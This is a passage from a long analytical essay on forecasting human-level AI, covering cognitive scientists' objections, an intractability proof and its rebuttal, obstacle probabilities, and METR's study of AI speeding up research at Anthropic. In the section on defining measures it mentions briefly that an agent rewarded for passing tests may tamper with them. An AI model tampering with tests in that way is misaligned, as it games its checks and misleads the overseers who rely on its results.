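The use of prior knowledge has changed most clearly. A typical network of 2018 started each task with almost no knowledge, whereas a language model uses what it learned from a vast amount of text. The ability to build things from parts has changed just as much, since language models can now write large programs, which consist of functions that call other functions. Lake himself helped to show that training could produce this ability when he and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that an ordinary kind of network, trained on many small made-up languages, could combine new words according to new rules about as well as people did.

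It is harder to judge whether an AI system understands causes. A programming agent that changes one line and reruns the tests is doing an experiment, which is also how people learn about causes. But the agent may also know from millions of examples which change usually fixes which error, so its success may not show that it understands the cause. Intuitive psychology raises a similar problem. In 2023 Ullman made small changes to standard stories that test whether someone understands another person's false belief, such as putting the contents in a transparent bag. GPT-3.5, which had answered the original stories correctly, got the changed ones wrong. That model is now very old, but a right answer to a famous story is still weak evidence of understanding.

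Marcus has since argued that the newest systems support his view, because agents run programs and use other symbolic tools. He has a point, since a proof checker is clearly symbolic software. But this makes his list a poor reason to expect a long delay, because if deep learning needed a supplement, companies found a useful one within a few years.

The problems that remain on the lists are the need for large amounts of data, fixed weights and unreliable answers. AI researchers report the same problems today. The cognitive scientists deserve credit for naming them eight or nine years ago, but a forecaster shouldn't count them twice, as findings about both AI and the mind.

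### Is learning to think like a person infeasible?

A more ambitious argument would rule out human-level AI for the foreseeable future, regardless of the trends. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases. For example, if every extra bit of input doubles the work, a 300-bit problem takes about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

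They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Each situation s is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like, and |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program's chance has to exceed that by ε(n). This margin may be small and shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is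 also non-negligible in this sense.

The other assumptions are generous too. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. A suitable program also definitely exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for a real company.

The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions that most experts believed but nobody had proved.

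Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could feed it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours. They could run it several times, test each program on new examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat a coin flip, a perfect program must exist, and if not, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. This procedure would solve the puzzle efficiently, but Hirahara showed that doing so is infeasible, so no such learning method can exist.

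Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems decoys, which look human-like only until someone tests them carefully. In the preprint of a follow-up article in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest go further and predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They allow in a footnote that AI may imitate people on well-defined tasks.

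#### The flaw in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a computer could efficiently generate, whereas Dr Ingenia needs only one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, such as grammar in speech and the rules in a chess game, and a method can use that structure even if it would fail on the puzzle's examples.

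He points out that nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being human behaviour. The same proof would therefore show that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection by subject, though computers have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof does establish that some learning problems are intractable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The stronger conclusion would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is one of the hard cases, and Guerzhoy doubts that this can easily be done. For example, a person encrypting messages with a secret key produces output that no method can learn to predict, but nobody would say that AI falls short of human intelligence because it can't guess the key. He concludes that the question remains open, and doesn't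 claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable.

The success of language models shows the gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice by a modest margin. A language model predicts the next word of human writing from tens of thousands of options, and it is right far more often than chance. Its predictions also tend to improve when it sees more of the preceding text, even though a longer text means a larger n. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ordinary writing covers only a small part of human behaviour, but then they would need a proof about the rest.

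Some other objections to the theorem are weaker. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory in general has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern deterministic methods that must solve every case. The complaint about having to solve every case is close to Guerzhoy's. The rest of the objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because Hirahara's result covers methods that use randomness and Dr Ingenia is allowed to make a great many mistakes.

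Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the broader idea that no feasible process can lead to a human-level mind, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour.

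Even if the proof were repaired, it might not apply to most of the forecasts it seems to undermine. It concerns humanlike behaviour, whereas the tests used in forecasts mostly measure whether AI can do the work. An AI accountant that gets a tax return right would pass such a test, even if no human accountant would have done it that way.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Some cognitive scientists think human-level AI is out of reach, but others think it has arrived. In a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current AI already has general intelligence by any reasonable standard. Their backgrounds include philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

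Chen and his colleagues base their case on the standard we apply to people. We consider a physicist intelligent even if she speaks no Mandarin or sometimes makes silly mistakes. They therefore say that general intelligence requires competence across many fields, with real depth in some of them, but not perfection or a human way of thinking. Among other evidence, they cite a 2025 experiment in which people held short text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was which. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They also answer the objection that AI needs too much data by arguing that how a system acquired an ability doesn't change whether it has it.

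Meyer (2026) makes a similar argument from computer science in *Yes AI is intelligent prove me wrong* and sees no evidence that the critics are right. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a researcher who works in both fields urges colleagues to learn from AI how much the scale and richness of experience matter, but warns that some of them would stridently disagree.

Researchers study abilities such as reasoning by giving people tasks, but van Rooij and Guest object that doing well at the tasks isn't the same as having the ability. They also warn against treating a good prediction as an explanation. People could predict the tides from tables long before they knew that the moon caused them, and a model that predicts what people will say may explain just as little about how they think.

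This is a fair warning to psychologists who want to use AI as a theory of the mind. It matters less for forecasting, because an AI system can perform well without explaining how the mind works. It would matter more for forecasting if AI succeeded on the tasks people had tested but failed on new ones. Van Rooij and Guest expect such failures, and the drop in the best models' scores when *Humanity's First Exam* demanded consistency gives them a little support.

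The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has made a different criticism. In a 2025 article in Science, she and three colleagues in the social sciences and statistics argued that large models aren't intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what other people have learned. On this view, asking whether a language model is as intelligent as a person is like asking the same of a library. The comparison was natural for chatbots that summarise what people have written. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs its own experiments or finds a new proof, because libraries don't produce new knowledge themselves.

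Much of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Even if Chen and his colleagues are entirely right, AI could still fail a test based on jobs, since someone can be generally intelligent and bad at a particular job. So a forecaster who uses such a test shouldn't choose an earlier date because of the Nature commentary, or a later one because of Gopnik's article.

### From the mind to a date

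The arguments from the study of the mind rarely come with dates, and dates are hard to add afterwards. AI has largely overcome four of the 13 items from the lists of 2017 and 2018. If each item has the same chance of being overcome in any year, half of any remaining items should be overcome every 16 years or so. Counting each "partly" in the table as half an item cuts this to about seven years, so slightly more generous scoring more than halves the wait. Neither figure allows for the possibility that human-level AI doesn't need every item.

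Marcus eventually made a dated prediction in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would still fail at least three of five tests at the end of 2029. AI would have to follow the events of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. By 2026 the cooking test looked the furthest from being passed. Tests like these are more useful to a forecaster than a claim that AI lacks some ingredient, because people can agree on whether AI has passed them.

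An argument that human-level AI is impossible lowers the chance that it arrives at all, rather than pushing back the expected date. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that an impossibility proof like van Rooij's is right, her forecast falls to 57%. For it to fall to 30%, she would have to give such a proof a 50% chance of being right. The existing proof doesn't justify anything close to that, because of the flaw Guerzhoy found.

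Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models and found that a surprising number were about learnability, meaning whether a model can learn something from a feasible amount of data. A large enough network could in principle represent a picture of the world and reason about causes, but a sceptic who says that models lack these abilities may still doubt that they can be learned this way. LeCun's argument for world models is of this kind, and so is Judea Pearl's argument that intelligence requires reasoning about what would happen if someone intervened.

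How much data a model needs is an empirical question whose answer depends on the kind of data, the design of the network and the training method, and companies keep changing all three. Cognitive scientists can measure how much children learn from small amounts of data, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. They can't tell from this how long engineers will take to match that efficiency, or whether companies will need to.

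## Whether a trend already includes its obstacles

A trend forecaster can accept everything that AI researchers and cognitive scientists say about missing abilities without changing the forecast. Researchers ran into obstacles throughout the years in which the time horizon kept doubling, and it kept doubling because they solved or worked around them. The slope of the line therefore already includes the time they lost. Someone who extends the line and then moves the date later because of obstacles has counted them twice.

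Suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months, and researchers spent three months of each doubling stuck on some problem. If the trend continues, the next seven doublings will take 49 months, including 21 months stuck. A forecaster who looks at today's problems and adds another 21 months assumes that researchers will now be stuck for six months per doubling. That may be right, but only if today's problems are harder than the old ones, and researchers who report obstacles rarely make that comparison.

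*Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries, but expect them to come because such discoveries have come at a certain rate so far.

### The 2023 exchange on Hofstadter's law

The best-known version of the argument comes from the dialogue that Habryka arranged, in which Kokotajlo told Erdil that Hofstadter's law doesn't apply to a measured trend. Cotra also thought that Kokotajlo's timetable allowed too little time for unexpected delays, and Erdil thought the same of Cotra's.

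They also disagreed about how large the law's correction should be. Kokotajlo would add about three years. Erdil would multiply the whole forecast, and thought adding a fixed number of years was a bad method without a special reason. The choice hardly matters for a short forecast, since adding three years to a 4-year forecast gives 7 years and doubling it gives 8. For a 13-year forecast, the results are 16 and 26 years.

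Kokotajlo argued that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, and that someone who extends a trend line isn't planning anything. But his own forecast was partly a plan. He could easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, and he doubled the wait because things take longer than he expects, which gave his median of 2027. He acknowledged that the early dates in his forecast were more prone to the planning fallacy than the later ones, which came from trends. His argument therefore applies better to someone who extends METR's chart than to his own forecast.

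During the dialogue he also wrote, as a thought experiment, a sequence of stages leading to superintelligence in late 2026. A few years later, in a comment on Habryka's dialogue, he judged that several stages had happened a few months late. Hofstadter's law would predict a delay for a plan, though this one was small.

Erdil's stronger argument was that the forecasting model itself could be wrong. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that a model based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly agree with Cotra's date. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to human-level AI and expected a much longer wait. This argument doesn't count anything twice, because a trend's past slope can't include the chance that the trend measures the wrong thing. Kokotajlo thought general uncertainty should widen a forecast in both directions,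 so if the best guess is 10 years, human-level AI could take 5 years or 20.

Erdil also gave an example of a trend forecast that was too early. As he remembered it, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If that happens in 2037, about when Cotra then expected it, it will have taken roughly twice as long as Moravec predicted. Computers kept getting faster, so he was probably wrong about what a fast enough computer could do.

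### The human genome project

Kurzweil's favourite example of a trend that overcame its obstacles is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA. As he tells it, the project had read only 1% after about seven years, and critics said it would need centuries. But the amount read was doubling every year, and 1% is only seven doublings from 100%. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) agrees that this is an excellent example of exponential progress surprising people who had forecast linear progress.

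Actual progress was less regular. The main centres had 6% of the sequence in 1998 and reached 90% in under two years, according to yourgenome's *What was the ‘draft sequence’ of the Human Genome Project?* That is nearly four doublings, whereas doubling every year would have produced two at most. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* attributes the faster pace to better technology and competition from private companies. In 1999 the project brought its target for a draft forward from December 2001 to the spring of 2000. Anyone who had started with Kurzweil's projection in 1998 and chosen a later date to allow for obstacles would have made the forecast less accurate.

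But the draft had gaps and errors. NHGRI, the American genome institute, had always treated a finished sequence as a separate, later goal. At the June 2000 press conference, a CNN reporter asked why the scientists hadn't waited until they were done. Walgate's *Public or private?* (2000) reports that they had sequenced 87% of the genome, but only 24% to the final standard of 99.99% accuracy. That accuracy lets doctors find single-letter mutations by comparing a patient's DNA with the reference, according to the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000).

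If the 6% of 1998 was also finished sequence, the finished part grew fourfold in about two years, as Kurzweil's rule predicts. It then took almost three more years to grow fourfold again. So the finished sequence doubled every 12 to 17 months, compared with about every six months for the draft.

Kurzweil also exaggerated how fast the cost fell. About 15 years after the project began, he said in an interview that the cost of reading one letter had halved every year, from ten dollars in 1990 to a penny. A thousandfold drop is only ten halvings, so each took about 18 months. Still, the project easily beat its cost target. The US Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists a goal of less than 25 cents per finished letter and an actual cost, by November 2002, of less than 9 cents.

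The example supports the double-counting argument, but the forecast was much easier because everyone knew roughly how many letters the genome had. The 6% figure was therefore a reliable measure of progress. Nobody can say what percentage of the way to human-level AI a 17-hour time horizon represents.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI and other companies were improving less than their developers had hoped, despite larger pretraining runs. One suspected cause was a shortage of new text to train on. In January 2025 Kokotajlo looked back at the Habryka dialogue and said he had expected this "data wall" to arrive later, at around the level of a GPT-6.

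OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, that September, and in December it demonstrated o3. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results went well beyond what people had anticipated, but that the version customers eventually got disappointed after such high expectations. METR's horizon then doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024. A forecaster who had moved the date later because of the November reports would have been wrong to do so.

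The reports were right about pretraining, as OpenAI's loss record shows, but companies got round the problem by spending more on reinforcement learning. So it matters which trend a forecaster extends. Pretraining loss tracks a single method, whereas the time horizon measures what the finished model can do, however it was trained, so gains from a new method can make up for an old one that has stalled.

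One such rescue doesn't guarantee another. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that the faster growth could be a one-time bump from o3, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. He had seen fairly good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by then, and it hadn't come close. But the double-counting argument only requires growth to continue, not to speed up.

Some people did not think the new method had kept the trend going. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes progress as slow and incremental, with moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini. It relies partly on mistakes the models made in casual use. But o3-mini was a small, cheap version of o3, so the comparison understates what the new method had achieved.

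The three forecasters in the dialogue reacted differently. By early 2025 Cotra expected human-level AI much sooner than before, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had predicted on programming tasks that take a few hours. Erdil cut his median forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Kokotajlo kept his at 2027 because test results had come faster than he expected but large new models had come more slowly.

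### When the argument fails

Moore's law, Kokotajlo's example of a trend that needs no correction for obstacles, held only because the industry put more and more work into overcoming them. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the resources behind AI stop growing at their recent rate, as computing power eventually must, each new obstacle will probably take longer to overcome than the trend implies.

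People who forecast early dates accept this too. A commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) gave human-level AI at least a 40% chance by 2040, but expected progress on tests to nearly halt if hardware stopped getting cheaper or easier to run in parallel and research funding stopped growing. In Erdil's typical scenario from 2023, companies keep scaling up for 5 to 10 years, until they train models with 10^28 to 10^30 operations. Shortages then slow the growth of computing power, and software improvements slow with it.

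A trend also can't include an obstacle that doesn't affect what it measures. To check this, a forecaster can ask whether solving the obstacle would raise the score. Fewer uncorrected mistakes would lengthen METR's time horizon, so its past growth already reflects the difficulty of making AI reliable. But each METR task starts from scratch with full instructions, so an agent that forgets everything afterwards scores as well as one that remembers it for months. Continual learning and physical skill could both remain unsolved for twenty years without slowing the trend.

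In 2023, Cotra expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could do programming tasks of an hour or more. By January 2025, agents were doing programming tasks of several hours, but she still had no assistant good enough to use. Programming had advanced faster than she forecast, but little could be inferred from that about whatever was holding up the assistant.

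The argument also fails if the goal requires every ability but the trend measures an average. Scientists declared the Human Genome Project complete in 2003, after 13 years, when they had sequenced about 99% of the gene-containing regions. Highly repetitive stretches elsewhere were still missing because the machines read DNA in short pieces, and scientists couldn't tell where nearly identical pieces belonged. The remaining stretches took another 19 years, until 2022, although the 2003 sequence was good enough for most purposes.

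*Thoughts on short timelines* applied this to AI. If intelligence is a collection of many distinct skills, human-level AI needs progress in many areas. One commenter gave the example of a corporate executive, whose work includes planning strategy and meeting the company's stakeholders. AI can take over many of an executive's tasks without being able to do the whole job.

The post also shows that extrapolation doesn't always favour an early date. Its author saw too few ground-breaking results in the progress up to 2018, and put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%. This estimate was based on an impression of how often breakthroughs happened rather than a measured quantity, so it depended on which results the author counted. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, didn't strike the author as exceptional.

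### Five obstacles instead of one

Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of solving a particular obstacle in any year. The chance that they fail for five years running is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so they have an 83% chance of solving it within five years. If there are k such obstacles, all independent and each with a yearly chance p, then

chance of solving all k within t years = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^k

For five obstacles and five years, this is 0.832^5, or about 40%.

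| Years | One obstacle solved | All five solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 51% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |
| 6 | 88% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% |

Researchers have about even odds of solving any given obstacle within two years, but need six years for even odds of solving all five. After five years, they would on average have solved slightly more than four. A chart of abilities gained would look almost complete, yet there would be a 60% chance that at least one ability was still missing.

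The forecast depends heavily on how human-level AI is defined. If AI could pass the test with any one of the five obstacles unsolved, its chance of passing within five years would be 80%, nearly as high as the chance of solving a single obstacle. Forecasts about "every task" and "virtually all tasks" can therefore be years apart even when the forecasters agree on everything else.

The 40% also holds only if solving one obstacle doesn't affect the chance of solving the others. Suppose a single advance, perhaps a much better way of learning from few examples, would remove all five. The next table keeps the total chance of solving each obstacle at 30% a year and changes only how much of it comes from the shared advance. In the 10% row, for example, an obstacle remains at the end of the year only if neither the shared advance nor its own solution arrives, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.78,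 or 70%.

| Yearly chance of the shared advance | Yearly chance of a separate solution to each obstacle | All five solved within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 22% | 52% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 68% |
| 30% | 0% | 83% |

So two people can agree about each obstacle and still disagree by a factor of two about the chance of solving all five. The yearly chance of solving each obstacle matters as much. Lowering it from 30% to 20% would reduce the chance of solving all five from 40% to 14%, and raising it to 40% would increase that chance to 67%. Forecasters already argue about how soon companies will solve continual learning or reliability, but they seldom say whether they think the same advance would solve both. They can't turn a list of obstacles into a date without deciding this.

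There is evidence both for and against the obstacles sharing solutions. Learning from fewer examples would probably help with judgement and continual learning too. Suppose one solution would resolve those three difficulties, while reliability and vision each need their own. If each solution independently has an 83.2% chance of being found within five years, the chance of finding all three is 0.832^3, or 58%. However, reinforcement learning made models far better at mathematics and programming, but they kept making silly mistakes about pictures.

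Work on one obstacle can also make another harder to solve. A company that moves its best researchers from vision to continual learning makes it more likely that continual learning will be solved and less likely that vision will. A model that updates its weights every night might become less reliable, because new training can damage old skills. If each of the five obstacles has an 83% chance of being solved, each has about a 17% chance of remaining. In the worst case, no two would ever remain together, so those chances would add up to about 84%, and the chance of solving all five would be only 16%.

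Even obstacles that need quite different solutions aren't independent if they all depend on how fast research goes in general. Suppose five obstacles each have the same yearly chance of being solved, and a forecaster thinks that chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The chance of solving any one of them within five years is then 69%, and the chance of solving all five is 43%. Treating them as independent would give only 16%. A shortage of computing power would slow work on all of them, and AI that could do AI research would speed it up, so the forecaster should expect progress on one to come with progress on the others.

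## Whether automated AI research would remove the obstacles

An AI that forgets what its users taught it and misjudges what a client wants might still help to build a successor without these flaws. A forecaster who believes this can accept most reports of obstacles in current systems and still expect human-level AI within a few years. Several people brought their forecasts forward in the autumn of 2026 for roughly this reason. One was Patel, who had been doubtful earlier because AI failed to learn on the job.

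### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

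He argues that AI will soon do AI research as well as anyone, because it has become extremely good at problems whose answers are easy to check, and AI research consists largely of such problems. He expects AI to then make many years of progress in one. Because the improvements will be general, he thinks they will supply the abilities that AI now lacks.

Patel's evidence for the start of the chain comes from mathematics. In about two years, AI went from failing most high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without being able to do either, and that persistence and wide knowledge were enough for a result people had assumed required a kind of creativity.

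He thinks AI research suits these strengths even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than one good new concept. An AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model for less money, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because several researchers had already recognized that attention, its central mechanism, was useful.

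The example is less convincing than it looks because the right combination of known ideas is easy to see only afterwards. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas and had to choose which to pursue. METR's tests suggest that AI is still poor at this kind of judgement. AI could compensate by trying far more ideas than people can, though each trial uses computing power.

#### Defining the right measure

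Cindy Wu objected on X that raising a system's score on a measure is the easy part, and that most of the work of making AGI is finding measures that a system can't game. A company that rewards an agent for passing tests may get an agent that tampers with the tests. If AI research mainly consists of turning vague aims into good measures, it isn't very verifiable.

Patel answered that several good measures already exist, including pretraining loss on unseen text. Others would work for any kind of AI system, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

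The video game measure is a good reply for sample efficiency, because it is quick to score and tests learning directly. A similar measure for judgement is harder to think of, because a quick substitute for slow results, such as agreement with experts, is the sort of measure Wu was worried about.

Wu had also complained that Patel assumed AI would simply automate the production of training data. Patel had paid for a study of this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. So automated researchers could probably do this too. But the study covered pretraining, so it offers little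 evidence about how a company would get data on what an employee learns in six months at a hospital.

#### Will the improvements be general?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with much of Patel's picture but not its conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips at once. He thinks experiments will become much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers at AI companies expect AI to overtake them because they see how fast it is improving at the engineering part of their jobs.

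The evidence so far supports both views a little. Reasoning models spread from mathematics and programming to many other fields, as Patel says, but they helped much less with vision.

Patel's argument also depends on a very large speed-up. He expects one year to bring as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted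 no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared its growth after October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
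|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 come from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and METR thought most versions of the assumption fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

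The result depends a good deal on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. But there could have been both a jump and a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that growth at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate then fitted quite well.

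METR suggested two reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The lower figure would also make sense if, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic sped up a year after OpenAI. Anthropic's growth in the earlier period would then have been unusually slow, while the industry's already included OpenAI's faster growth.

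#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was the biggest. The 80% figure is the weakest number in the study, since Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share and METR called its own judgement substantially uncertain.

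AI mostly helped people who were still doing the research. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried many more. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff had seen "signs of life".

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. dprkay observes that in one place the report replaces a researcher's favoured explanation for the data with a note that a non-AI factor has been redacted. Anthropic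 also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe.

Readers therefore can't check METR's estimate of AI's share, and can check the doubling only in part. Not all the redacted material counted against sceptics, as the missing non-AI factor shows. But Anthropic's earlier public statements had understated the speedup. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that its private report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

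The study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that progress may not extend to messier ones. It is still fairly strong evidence that Anthropic sped up. It surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

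She treats a model's capability as the product of two things, the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Growth rates of a product add up, so

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute half of the total growth, say 1 unit a year. To double the total from 2 units a year to 4 while compute still adds 1, efficiency has to add 3, so research on better methods must be going three times as fast. If efficiency used to contribute two thirds of the growth, research must be going 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

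Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of research = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, because the labour needed rises with the square of the increase in pace. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. Her final estimate, which is very uncertain, is that labour would have to become about 10 times as productive. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since large teams spend so much time coordinating.

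Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying that AI made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement is less impressive than Cotra suggests, because the number came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a staff survey about AI's usefulness provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

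The estimate also depends heavily on the doubling. If the true acceleration was 1.4 times, and compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, research on methods would be 1.8 times as fast. Labour would then need to be only about 3.2 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most published forecasts, including the AI 2027 team's, were later. She stresses that her result depends on the acceleration compounding, and a single year of faster progress can't show that it will.

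### Which part of the feedback loop has evidence

Davidson, who built the outside-view model of AI timelines, divides the loop into stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks how much each stage passes on to the next:

1. Higher capability provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort raises capability.

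Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. If a 10% improvement leads to a 12% improvement, the gains grow with each round of the loop, but they shrink if it leads to only 8%. The size of the next improvement depends on every stage of the loop, so a weak stage can cancel out a strong one.

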